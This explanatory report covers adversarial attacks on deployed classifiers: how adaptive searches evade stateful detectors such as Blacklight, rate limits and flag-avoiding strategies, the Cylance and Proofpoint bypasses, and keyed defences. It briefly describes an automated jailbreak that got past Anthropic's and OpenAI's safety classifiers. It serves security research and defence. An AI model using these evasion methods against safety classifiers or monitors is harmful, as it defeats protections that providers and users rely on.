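Blacklight compares queries from all accounts, so opening more accounts doesn't help. It often detected an attack after a handful of queries. Even when simulated attacks had a perfect gradient and needed only one query per step, it detected 100% of those based on Carlini and Wagner's method and 81% of those based on another standard white-box attack. The service clears its record of past queries about once a day to save space. According to Blacklight's designers, an attacker who waited for each reset before continuing would need about three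 years to finish even the fastest successful attack.

### What adaptive attacks did to the detectors

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) adapted six search methods to evade four detectors, including Blacklight and the 2019 detector. Ordinary attacks on Blacklight never succeeded. The adapted attacks used information from the detector's refusals, and for every combination of detector and dataset, at least one succeeded 99% of the time or more.

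Some of these attacks were targeted. On ImageNet with Blacklight in place, the adapted NES reached the chosen label for all 100 test images, in an average of 10,551 queries. On CIFAR-10, it needed about 1,540 queries, compared with roughly 900 without a detector. Feng and colleagues estimate that the extra queries would cost an attacker between $1 and $18.

Label-only attacks were less successful. The adapted HopSkipJump reached the chosen label for only half of the ImageNet images that Blacklight protected, and it needed 27,620 queries on average when it succeeded. A provider that both hides the scores and runs a detector may therefore be better protected than by either measure alone. Against PIHA, another fingerprint-based detector, however, the same attack succeeded on 91% of the images.

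Attackers could evade the 2019 detector without changing their search. It can react only after about 50 queries from one account, and the attacker can then continue from another. Square Attack needed two accounts per image on average, and HopSkipJump needed 21.

Making a detector stricter also causes it to reject more queries from honest customers. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of ordinary images it wrongly rejected rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. On a service with a million ordinary queries a day, that would mean 9,000 wrongful rejections instead of 2,000. All six adapted attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

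Some honest customers routinely send near-duplicates, such as thousands of security camera pictures of the same doorway. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) mixed attack queries with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. At its default settings, Blacklight had a false-positive rate of 31% in the CIFAR-10 test and 42% in the ImageNet test, mostly because of the stills. Tuning it to stop flagging the stills cut the share of attack queries it caught from 97% to 67% on CIFAR-10, and from 91% to 54% on ImageNet.

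Their own detector adds a second check. After collecting at least 15 similar queries, it tracks how the score for the original label changes from one query to the next. In a search, each query builds on the answers to earlier ones, so the scores tend to follow a trend. The scores for the camera stills mostly showed no trend. The detector caught nearly all the attack queries, with an average false-positive rate of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. In a separate test on 100 series of successive camera stills, it raised no false alarms.

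Lee and colleagues report that the detector also withstands the 2023 adaptive attack. That attack predates the check on score trends and wasn't designed to hide such trends, so the result doesn't show what an attacker who knew about the check could achieve.

Detectors of this kind cannot recognise a search that ends before a pattern appears. A transfer attack sends a single image, and the hybrid attack that adjusts the weights of its surrogates needs about three queries. Even an unmodified Square Attack fooled the classifier protected by PIHA on 28% of the ImageNet images, after about three queries each. Those attacks were untargeted, and a search for a chosen label without surrogates would usually take enough queries to be noticed.

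### Are rate limits enough?

A provider can limit how many queries each account sends, but whether this obstructs the search depends on the attack. The table assumes a limit of 1,000 queries per account per day and uses query counts from the earlier experiments.

| Goal | Queries | Time with one account | Accounts needed to finish in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Square Attack, with scores | 2,859 | 3 days | 3 |
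| Targeted HopSkipJump, labels only | 20,000 | 20 days | 20 |
| Targeted NES, score rebuilt from labels | 2.7 million | over 7 years | 2,700 |
| Recovering the weights of a small digit classifier | 3 million | over 8 years | 3,000 |

A rate limit can make the slowest methods impractical for someone with one account, but it barely delays the efficient ones and does not affect transfer attacks. A stricter limit would also shut out honest customers, such as a company that wants to label its photo archive. Debenedetti and colleagues note that Facebook let users upload 1,000 images at once in a single album.

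Well-funded attackers can also open many accounts. Under the limit in the table, the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic alleged in February 2026 could together send 24 million queries a day. So per-account limits are much more useful if the provider can link accounts that belong to the same customer, or compare queries across all accounts as Blacklight does.

Charging for queries has the same weakness. An attacker who needs only a few images pays little for the search, and raising the price would affect every paying customer.

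### Why some queries cost more than others

Bans are a greater threat to someone who is trying to get forbidden content past a filter. Each time the filter recognises the content, the service has a reason to examine or close the account. Debenedetti and colleagues call these flagged queries and write the cost of an attack as

total queries × c₀ + flagged queries × c_flagged,

where c₀ is the ordinary cost of a query and c_flagged is the additional cost of a flag.

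Label-only searches raise many flags because they test images near the boundary between permitted and forbidden, where about half of all small changes produce a forbidden image. To measure this, Debenedetti and colleagues treated each ImageNet photograph's original label as forbidden. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to reduce the change to the photograph to the stated size.

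| Attack | Size of change | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 0.031 per pixel value | 328 | 244 |
| HopSkipJump | total distance of 10 | 1,752 | 953 |
| Sign-OPT | total distance of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| Boundary Attack | total distance of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| OPT | total distance of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 |

Account bans can make an attack expensive even when its queries are cheap. Suppose a new account costs the attacker $1 and the service closes it after ten flags, so each flag costs $0.10. At Clarifai's 2018 price, HopSkipJump's 1,752 queries would cost about $4, but its 953 flags would add $95 and use up 96 accounts.

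Attackers can reduce the number of flags by sending more permitted queries. A binary search for the boundary between a permitted image and a forbidden one takes few queries, but about half of them raise a flag. Moving in small steps along the line from the permitted image to the forbidden one raises only one flag, but may take thousands of queries. A compromise is to take large steps until the first flag, then go back one large step and continue in small ones. If the line has 10,000 small steps and each large step covers 100 of them, this takes at most about 200 queries and raises two flags.

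The modified RayS attack raised less than half as many flags as the original and needed two to three times as many queries, which is a good trade. Debenedetti and colleagues also tried the modified attack on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 ImageNet photographs that another such filter had flagged with high confidence. It reached a median change of 0.125, which is noticeable, after 79 flags, compared with 172 for the original attack. The commercial detector was harder to fool than the research models, probably because it accepts only ordinary image files, which rules out very small steps.

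For HopSkipJump, avoiding flags this way usually costs more than it saves. The modified version reduced flags by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries. At the prices in the example above, it would save at most about $42 in flags and add at least $670 in unflagged queries. It makes sense only if a flag costs about a thousand times as much as an unflagged query. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that such attacks can send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and argues that attackers should weigh both costs instead of treating unflagged queries as free.

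An attacker who avoids flags has to send even more versions of the same image, which should make the search easier for a stateful detector to recognise. A provider that both bans accounts for flagged content and looks for near-duplicates across accounts is therefore harder to attack than one that does only one of these. Bans for flagged content don't help when no label is forbidden, because an attacker who wants a photograph of skiers labelled "dog", for example, can send thousands of versions of it without any being flagged.

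*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that an automated search could get past production safety classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI. The search took 660,000 and 800,000 queries respectively, on accounts exempt from bans, and raised many flags. The paper therefore recommends monitoring across queries as well as checking each one.

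## Have attackers used these methods on deployed systems?

The UK AI Security Institute ran its search against Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers to test whether such an attack was possible. The researchers who tested services from Google, Amazon and Clarifai had the same aim, and none of them stood to gain from the wrong outputs. There is little public evidence of attacks by spammers, fraudsters or malware authors, and most of it concerns much simpler methods.

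### What the incident records contain

The AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) report that searching the database returned only two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These numbers are very small, even though a keyword search misses reports that use other words.

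MITRE, a US non-profit, keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. The training company EC-Council counts 57 "real-world" case studies in it. Not all of them were crimes, because ATLAS also includes researchers' exercises, such as the attack on Cylance described below, which PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* lists as an exercise.

ATLAS now also grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "realized" means an attacker has used the technique in a real incident. In release 2026.07, MITRE (2026) gives this grade to acquiring public AI artifacts, such as models and datasets. Downloading a public model is often the first step of a transfer attack, but attackers acquire models for many other purposes, so the grade doesn't show that anyone has carried out a transfer attack for gain. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through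 Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new case studies from one project, which also expanded the catalogue's coverage of language models and AI agents.

All records of attacks on deployed systems are incomplete, because a spammer whose messages get through has no reason to report it, and the company that runs the filter may never notice.

### Cylance's malware detector

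In 2019, BlackBerry's security company Cylance sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to recognise malicious files. Cylance's chief scientist told Vice that the network used 4 million features of each file. Cylance did not publish which features counted most, but the product ran on the customer's own computer. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports that two researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber bought a copy and reverse-engineered it. The program logged a score for every file, from −1,000 for the most malicious to 1,000 for the most harmless. The researchers could therefore test files on their own machine, where a query limit or a stateful detector on Cylance's servers would not have stopped them.

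The researchers expected to spend weeks or months looking for the most important features, but found that Cylance had whitelisted certain legitimate programs to avoid false alarms, and that the model gave too much weight to signs of those programs. The model rated a malicious file as harmless if it carried such signs, even though the file still did the same damage. Adding them to WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, raised its score from −1,000 to 545, where higher means safer. The same method got about 84% of nearly 400 malicious files past the detector.

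Unlike the searches on image classifiers, the attack had no perturbation budget, because a malware author needs the file to run but doesn't need it to look unchanged. It also required only one search, whereas Square Attack and HopSkipJump start a new search for every image.

The researchers went to the press before telling Cylance. The company began deploying a fix within three days, and BlackBerry (2019) disputed that the bypass was universal. The fix added checks for tampering, made the model less sensitive to any one group of features and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives Cylance's own estimate of the success rate as 50%, and points out that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. The centre, which coordinates responses to software flaws, expected the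 fix to stop the published disguise but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" allowed others.

That September, BlackBerry announced that the updated product had detected every altered file in a test it had requested from the testing company SE Labs. The test used the original technique and some additional ones. This is good evidence that the fix worked against those techniques, but a new one might still succeed.

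### Proofpoint's mail filter

Proofpoint kept its spam-filtering model secret, but its software wrote the model's scores into each email's header, the block of technical information that travels with the message. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, explains that someone who collected these scores could build a copy of the model and use it to write emails that the filter would rate more favourably. In the terms used for image classifiers, the copy is a surrogate and the emails are a transfer attack.

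Outsiders could see the scores because some customers' mail servers returned undeliverable messages with the header still attached. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint advises customers to reject such messages earlier and says they can also switch the header off. With both changes, outsiders would learn little or nothing about the filter's verdict.

Proofpoint rated the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. It says the copied score is an intermediate value that the product does not use directly to block spam. It also says most customers run a second engine, which updates its model in real time and separately for each recipient, and that the spam rules change every five minutes. These are good reasons to expect a copy to lose accuracy quickly, but they are the vendor's own claims, and neither Proofpoint nor the NVD entry reports how many emails written with the copy would have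 reached an inbox.

Both flaws came from information the products exposed outside the model, in a log file in one case and a mail header in the other. The official notices do not mention criminals using either flaw.

### What phishers do

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples among real phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. They worked with a security company whose detector uses several image classifiers to spot copied logos and login forms. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most popular targets. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these pages, until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the classifiers.

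The phishers used simple tricks that require neither a surrogate model nor queries. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped the logo or other parts of the page on 20, and left out the name on 16. Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used methods like these for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

The sample, however, contains only pages that left the detector unsure, so it probably misses the most successful adversarial examples. If an attacker had used a gradient to make the detector confident that a page was harmless, nobody would have sent that page for review. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot prove how a page was made without asking the attacker. The study does show that simple tricks are common and sometimes work.

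The title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* also doesn't rule out the use of Square Attack or SimBA, since neither computes gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, a 2025 study of a deployed malware detector, notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones instead of using the gradient.

Even that kind of search is impractical against the detectors that companies use to spot intruders on their networks, because outsiders normally cannot query them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) therefore considers blind changes, made without feedback, the most practical attack on these detectors.

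Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam defences, which give an attacker some feedback, though it is hard to interpret. The first layer looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the last examines content with the kind of classifier that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer does not learn which layer was responsible, and the same post can get different responses. This would hinder a search that compares thousands of answers, and the first layer might block such a search outright. One of the study's authors worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, and the description includes no figures on how much spam gets through.

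### What practitioners worry about

Several surveys from 2020 to 2022, summarised by Apruzzese and colleagues, suggest that companies have seen little reason to prepare for attacks. In one, most participants from 28 companies did not know how to respond to attacks on their models, and worried mainly about tampering with training data. In another, researchers asked hundreds of practitioners about defences, and the general reaction was "Why do so?" A study of phone apps found that 41% of those using machine learning left their models unprotected, so an attacker could get the parameters without any search.

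These surveys measure concern about attacks rather than how often they happen, and they predate the widespread use of large language models. In 2020, the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve tampering with training data, model theft or adversarial examples. But the handful of reports of such attacks in the AI Incident Database for 2022 do not suggest anything on that scale.

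### Can a company design the risk away?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), argue that most companies should change the system around the model before adopting a robust one. Robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

Their argument starts from a comparison of expected costs. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy a robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does no worse on attacks than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, and training costs nothing extra, the robust model is worth having when

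pA > z.

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

The result changes greatly when a successful attack costs more than an ordinary mistake. With the same accuracy and share of attacks, a robust model could give up 8.7 points if an attack cost ten times as much as a mistake, and about 48 points if it cost a hundred times as much. Raff and colleagues accept that attacks can cost more, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that will not return the money. For a company in that position, the researchers' argument depends on other measures making attacks rarer.

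Suggested defenses include requiring a credit card or registration, adding rules that do not depend on the model, and retraining regularly so that prepared attacks stop working. Companies are also advised to check a random sample of decisions by hand. If 1,000 checked decisions include no attack, a company can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.3% of its inputs.

Some of these measures are weaker than others. Quarterly retraining may spoil an attack prepared months earlier, but a typical targeted Square Attack would finish in under two minutes at the query rate Google's vision service once allowed. Registration did not prevent the thousands of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic alleged in its dispute over copied language models. Raff and colleagues also cite a success rate of 33% or less for attackers with imperfect knowledge of the target. The 2026 transfer attacks on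 closed multimodal models succeeded considerably more often, though by a lenient measure.

To test the argument, Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases, mostly from ATLAS. Criminals made money by deceiving a model in only one of them. A Chinese government tax office used face recognition to approve invoices, and fraudsters obtained $77 million with stolen photographs and deepfakes (convincing artificial videos of a person). They imitated real faces and, as far as the account goes, did not search for adversarial examples. A more robust classifier might still have accepted the false videos. Raff and colleagues suggest that the office should have registered people in person and given each a cryptographic key to sign with.

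### When the model is the only barrier

The argument is weakest where nothing else checks the model's decision. Cylance's product also used signatures and hand-written rules, but its chief scientist said the AI took precedence. When the Skylight researchers ran disguised malware on a machine protected by the product, nothing stopped it. Raff and colleagues themselves conclude that making the model more robust was one of the few workable remedies, because anyone could buy the product and study it.

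The CERT Coordination Center recommended adding checks elsewhere on the network, such as on the mail server. A company can do that, but a home user with one antivirus program usually can't. Most Proofpoint customers were better protected because they had a second engine behind the one that researchers copied.

Raff and colleagues also recommend robust models for some governments, banks and companies that supply models for other companies' products. These organisations face attackers with more money or more to gain, and a single successful attack may justify months of preparation.

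### What would make systematic search more common?

Lower query prices would probably change little for someone who wants a few adversarial examples. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, participants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors that returned scores. Four teams succeeded on every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. At Clarifai's 2018 price, 9,982 queries would have cost $24, and 320 would have cost less than $1. The winning team of two submitted its last entry after 42 days, while the third-placed contestant, working alone, finished in 12. The winners spent some of that time waiting to see what others did, but their labour would still have cost far more than the queries they saved. Cheaper queries would matter more for attacks that need millions of them, such as recovering a network's parameters.

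Public tools for these attacks have been available since at least 2019, when a CERT Coordination Center notice named CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Developers can use these tools to test their models, but they are also available to attackers. *ATLAS-AL* (2026) presents a targeted search with a fixed query budget for security audits. The search found targeted failures even in image classifiers trained to resist attacks. Such software makes a search easier to run, but an attacker still has to adapt it to a particular service and keep the altered file or webpage working.

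Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in a 2022 discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. In his view, the optimisation itself is cheap, and the expensive part for criminals is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious feature in common. AI agents could reduce that cost. Researchers are already testing whether they can. The tasks in *AIRTBench* (2025), a benchmark for language models that attack other systems on their own, include fooling image and audio classifiers.

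Criminals have also begun to use AI in their operations. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) draws on a year of investigations at Anthropic into such attackers, and MITRE has added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to its general catalogue of cyberattacks (*Updates*, 2026). This is evidence that attackers delegate technical work to AI, but not that they have used it to search for adversarial examples.

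Attackers also need a reason to change methods, and a phisher who can evade detection by blurring a logo has none. Raff and colleagues expect attackers to have a reason if companies improve only their ordinary security, because attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option. They therefore advise companies to plan for robust models in the long term, even where other measures are enough today.

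## Is secrecy a security measure worth relying on?

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher must not need secrecy and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle says that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon shortened it in 1949 to "the enemy knows the system".

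The reasoning is practical. Thousands of soldiers may use the same cipher, and sooner or later the enemy will capture a machine or bribe someone who knows how it works. If security depends on the design, the army has to build and distribute a new cipher, whereas if it depends only on the key, the army can pick another key the same day.

Security engineers call reliance on a hidden design "security through obscurity", usually as a criticism. The locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs made an early version of this criticism in 1851, after showing the public how to pick the best locks of the time. When people worried that he was helping burglars, he replied that burglars already knew much more than he could teach them.

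The principle is that a system should stay secure even if its design is disclosed. The owner of such a system can still keep the design secret as an extra layer of defense, as governments often do with the ciphers that protect classified material.

There is also evidence that disclosure helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared software flaws that became public in full detail with flaws whose details reached fewer people. After full disclosure, a first attack was more likely, and attacks spread faster and reached more targets. *Gaming Security by Obscurity* makes a theoretical case for obscurity, treating security as a game in which each side has incomplete information. It raises the possibility of programs that are as hard to reverse-engineer as modern ciphers are to break, but nobody has shown how to write them for this purpose.

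### When does hiding a defence help?

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) tries to reconcile the programmers' slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships". In his model, which one applies depends on how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
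|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

A company whose software runs on millions of computers may benefit a lot from disclosing how it works, because outsiders find flaws and every user needs to know about the repair. An army gets no such benefit from publishing a map of its traps, which only helps the enemy.

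An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), explains why computers usually differ from military bases. Swire's example is a pit covered with leaves. It works well on the first intruder, but anyone who has seen it will step around it and can tell others where it is. Hiding a defence therefore helps less when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), Swire presents the model as a way to ask how far Kerckhoffs's assumption holds outside cryptography.

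Secrecy is a weak defense when the public can query a model. An attacker can send thousands of queries for a few dollars, learn something from every answer, and download the attack software for free. Attackers mostly share methods, but they can also reuse some specific discoveries, such as the disguise that worked against Cylance's detector.

Swire also describes a program with twelve ways in, eleven of them booby-trapped to freeze the program permanently. A hacker with one copy has a one-in-twelve chance of picking the safe way, but with twelve copies is certain to find it. A service that closes an account after a forbidden query sets the same kind of trap, which protects the service only as long as new accounts are hard to get.

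Surveillance is the main exception. An intruder who falls into a pit learns where it is, but can walk past a hidden camera without noticing it. A detector that rejects suspicious queries gives information away as the pit does, and the adapted attacks on Blacklight used its rejections to evade it. By Swire's reasoning, a provider would reveal less by recording the queries silently and closing the account later, although the attacker would get useful answers in the meantime.

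A defender can also vary the hidden defenses, so that what attackers learn from one attack helps them little in the next. Swire suggested in 2001 that companies might ship standard software in "five or fifty or five million separate versions", so that an attack that worked on one copy would fail on the next.

The model is hard to apply to a real service because the owner has to guess how much attackers learn. Adam Shostack raised this problem in *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the blog Shostack + Friends, and noted that an owner who guesses too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that the amount is often hard to estimate. The history of query attacks supports them. From ZOO's results in 2017, a company could have concluded that a targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier takes millions of queries and usually fails. Two years later, Square Attack needed about 900 times fewer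 queries and succeeded on every image.

Secrecy is worth more against unskilled attackers. Security experts told Swire in 2001 that knowledge of new attacks often spread surprisingly slowly, because many attackers only followed a script and got stuck when a step failed. This benefit will shrink if AI agents can diagnose and fix the failed step.

### Are a model's parameters like a key?

Kerckhoffs allowed one secret, the key, so a company might argue that its model's parameters are its key. A good key is random and easy to replace, and using it does not reveal it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the last two conditions to machine learning. It allows a defence to keep a small amount of information secret if the owner can easily replace that information and an attacker can't learn anything about it by querying the system.

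A 128-bit encryption key is chosen at random from about 3 × 10³⁸ equally likely values, and with a good cipher a guess that gets all but one bit right is as useless as any other wrong guess. A model can have billions of parameters, but training does not choose them at random. It starts from random values and then pushes models for the same task towards similar boundaries between labels, so two companies' models can share many weaknesses even if their parameters are completely different.

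An attacker can succeed even with a poor guess about the secret model. Liu, Chen and colleagues made targeted images using four public networks, and Clarifai's secret model gave 18% of them a label close to the chosen one.

A model's parameters are slow and expensive to replace. A computer can generate a new cryptographic key in a fraction of a second, but new parameters require retraining, which can take months for a large language model. Retraining may also help the owner little, because adversarial examples made for the old model often fool a new one trained on the same data.

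Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues proposed a remedy for this in 2024 called model versioning. The owner trains several versions of a classifier for the same task and mixes different hidden data, unrelated to the task, into the training set of each. Each version then learns some features that the others lack, so attacks prepared on a leaked version work less well on its replacement. However, each version needs its own training run, and the owner has to notice the leak. An attacker with access to the service can also start another search on the replacement.

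A good cipher can encrypt a huge number of messages without revealing its key, whereas every answer from a model depends on its parameters and reveals a little about them. Carlini and colleagues give a simple example of a bad secret, a fixed random vector that the owner adds to every output. Anyone who can predict the normal output can find the vector by subtracting that prediction from the output they receive. Queries quickly reveal the parameters of a linear classifier, but no published attack has recovered a whole commercial language model this way. The parameters of large models therefore come closest to being a key in how well they stay secret during use.

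Model parameters are also hard to guard. Kerckhoffs wanted keys that people could remember without written notes, but a 200-gigabyte model is as large as 12.5 billion 128-bit keys, and every group of machines that runs it needs access to a copy.

### Putting a real key into the model

If a model's parameters make a poor key, a company could add a separate secret key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposed this, citing Kerckhoffs. In its scenario, the attacker may know the architecture, have the training data and see the classifier's outputs, but does not know the key, which controls how the system transforms each image before classifying it.

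Shuffling all the pixels of an image with a secret key works for simple pictures such as digits, but it destroys the shapes that a classifier of photographs relies on. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, therefore shuffled only within small blocks:

1. Cut the image into blocks, for example of 4 by 4 pixels, or 48 colour values.
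2. Rearrange the values in each block in an order that the key determines, using the same order for every block.
3. Put the blocks back in their original places and classify the result with a network trained on images shuffled in the same way.

There are about 10⁶¹ possible orders for 48 values, far more than the number of 128-bit keys, so an attacker can't try them all. An attacker who has the network but uses the wrong order computes a gradient for the wrong image. AprilPyone and Kiya also tested two other transformations, and the one that encrypts pixel values worked best. With it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 92.30% to 91.48% under a standard gradient attack made without the key, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

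*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that bypasses the shuffling defence without using the key. The attacker has the classifier's parameters and training data. They put a small trainable network in place of the secret shuffling and train it until the classifier, which stays unchanged, labels ordinary images correctly. The small network need not resemble the secret shuffling. Once it is trained, the attacker can calculate gradients through both networks. With a budget of 8/255, the attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

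Rusu and colleagues also designed a stronger keyed defence, LINAC. For each image, it trains a tiny network to predict the colour at each position, using a 64-bit key to determine the network's starting values. It then passes the activity of the network's middle layer to the classifier. Under the attack with a trained front end, the classifier still labelled 35.32% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

But even with this key, a wrong guess can recover part of the classifier's accuracy. Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 wrong keys. The classifier got about 30% of the images right on average, and 57% with the best of these keys, compared with 93% with the correct one. A wrong key that revealed nothing would leave accuracy at about 10%, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes.

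These tests did not let the attacker send queries. Someone who can query the service doesn't need the key, because the service applies it to every image. In *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Iijima, Shiota and Kiya, 2024), a shuffled classifier was 93.78% accurate under a gradient attack made without the key, but only 0.43% accurate under Square Attack, which uses queries.

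They responded by training four classifiers with four different keys and averaging the scores of either all four or a random three for each query. The random choice makes it harder for an attacker to tell whether a small change to the input has helped.

| Keyed defence, tested on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy in the hardest test | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shuffling, tested by Rusu and colleagues | 96.98% | 0% | trained front end |
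| LINAC | 93.08% | 35.32% | trained front end |
| One shuffled classifier, tested by Iijima and colleagues | 97.69% | 0.43% | Square Attack |
| Random ensemble of four | 98.20% | 76.29% | AutoAttack |

AutoAttack is a standard set of three gradient-based attacks and Square Attack. The 76.29% result is impressive, but none of these attacks was designed for this ensemble. Its four classifiers allow only five combinations, so each image has at most five sets of scores. An attacker could average a few answers per image, which worked well against noisy scores, or train a front end as Rusu and colleagues did.

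Keys may be more useful for making copies of a model differ, as Swire suggested for ordinary software. *Sitatapatra* (2019) builds a key into the layers of a network, so that adversarial examples made for one copy do not transfer to a copy with another key. Someone who can observe a particular copy's inputs and outputs can still attack that copy. Using different keys could help a company that ships a model inside millions of devices, though replacing a key may require retraining the model, as it does in AprilPyone and Kiya's defence.

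### What does hiding the defence buy?

A company can also keep secret whether it has defended its model. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, estimated the value of this information. They ran nine untargeted transfer attacks, using 181 image classifiers as surrogates or targets. The defended classifiers came from RobustBench, a public collection of models built to resist adversarial examples.

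Attacks on undefended models worked best with undefended surrogates, while attacks on defended models usually worked best with defended ones. One attack, VNI-FGSM, raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models by 3.40 percentage points with an undefended surrogate and by 17.19 points with a defended one. Earlier tests of transfer attacks had used only undefended surrogates, which made defended models look safer than they were.

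Fenaux and colleagues then treated the choice of models as a game in which the attacker tries to maximize the number of wrong labels and the defender tries to minimize it. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the share of wrong labels in each case is as follows.

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| **Undefended surrogate** | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| **Defended surrogate** | 34.84% | 36.41% |

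If the defender announces the choice, the attacker will match it. The defender's best option is then the defended model, with 36.41% wrong labels. (The same models mislabel 28.34% of the photographs without any attack.)

A defender who keeps the choice secret can alternate at random. Let q be the share of the time that the undefended model is in use. The attacker can expect

58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 30.01 + 28.15q

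with an undefended surrogate, and

34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) = 36.41 − 1.57q

with a defended one. The defender does best when the two are equal, since the attacker then gains nothing by preferring either surrogate. This happens when q = 6.40/29.72, or 21.53%. The attacker gets 36.07% in both cases, so secrecy has saved the defender 0.34 points.

Alternating between defended and undefended models is risky and gains the defender little. If attackers found out which model was in use each time, their success rate would be 58.16% against the undefended one, and their average would rise to 41.09%. That is 4.68 points worse for the defender than using a defended model with no secret. By this calculation, alternating helps only if attackers learn the choice less than about 7% of the time. A company that kept the same model in place for a day would probably reveal it, because attackers could usually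 tell which kind was answering from about 30 test images altered using an undefended surrogate.

Secrecy doesn't help the defender against the same attack on CIFAR-10, because the defended model does better whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so the defender has no reason to alternate between models. Across nine attacks and two datasets, announcing the defence left the defender worse off in 11 of 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose between attacks, announcing it left the defender 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

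Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security. This is true in their game, but the game covers only transfer attacks. They exclude query-based attacks because they argue that rate limits can mostly stop them, but efficient searches need so few queries that this is not a safe assumption. They also suggest, but did not test, that hiding which of several quite different defences is in use might improve security more than hiding whether a model is defended at all.

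### What does hiding the parameters buy?

The game does not show how much keeping the parameters secret helps. A rough estimate is how much more a white-box attack achieves than the best transfer attack on the same kinds of model.

The table gives the share of images mislabeled, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues report transfer results for most of the models. In white-box tests, ordinary classifiers get almost nothing right under AutoAttack at these budgets, and the unprotected CIFAR-10 model that Iijima and colleagues tested had 0% accuracy. RobustBench publishes AutoAttack scores for the defended models, and a typical ImageNet model there mislabels about half of the photographs.

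| Model | No attack | Best transfer attack | With the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, CIFAR-10 | 6% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| Undefended, ImageNet | 24% | 71% | nearly 100% |
| Defended, ImageNet | 28% | 36% | about 50% |
| LINAC, CIFAR-10 | 7% | 63% | 65%, without the key |

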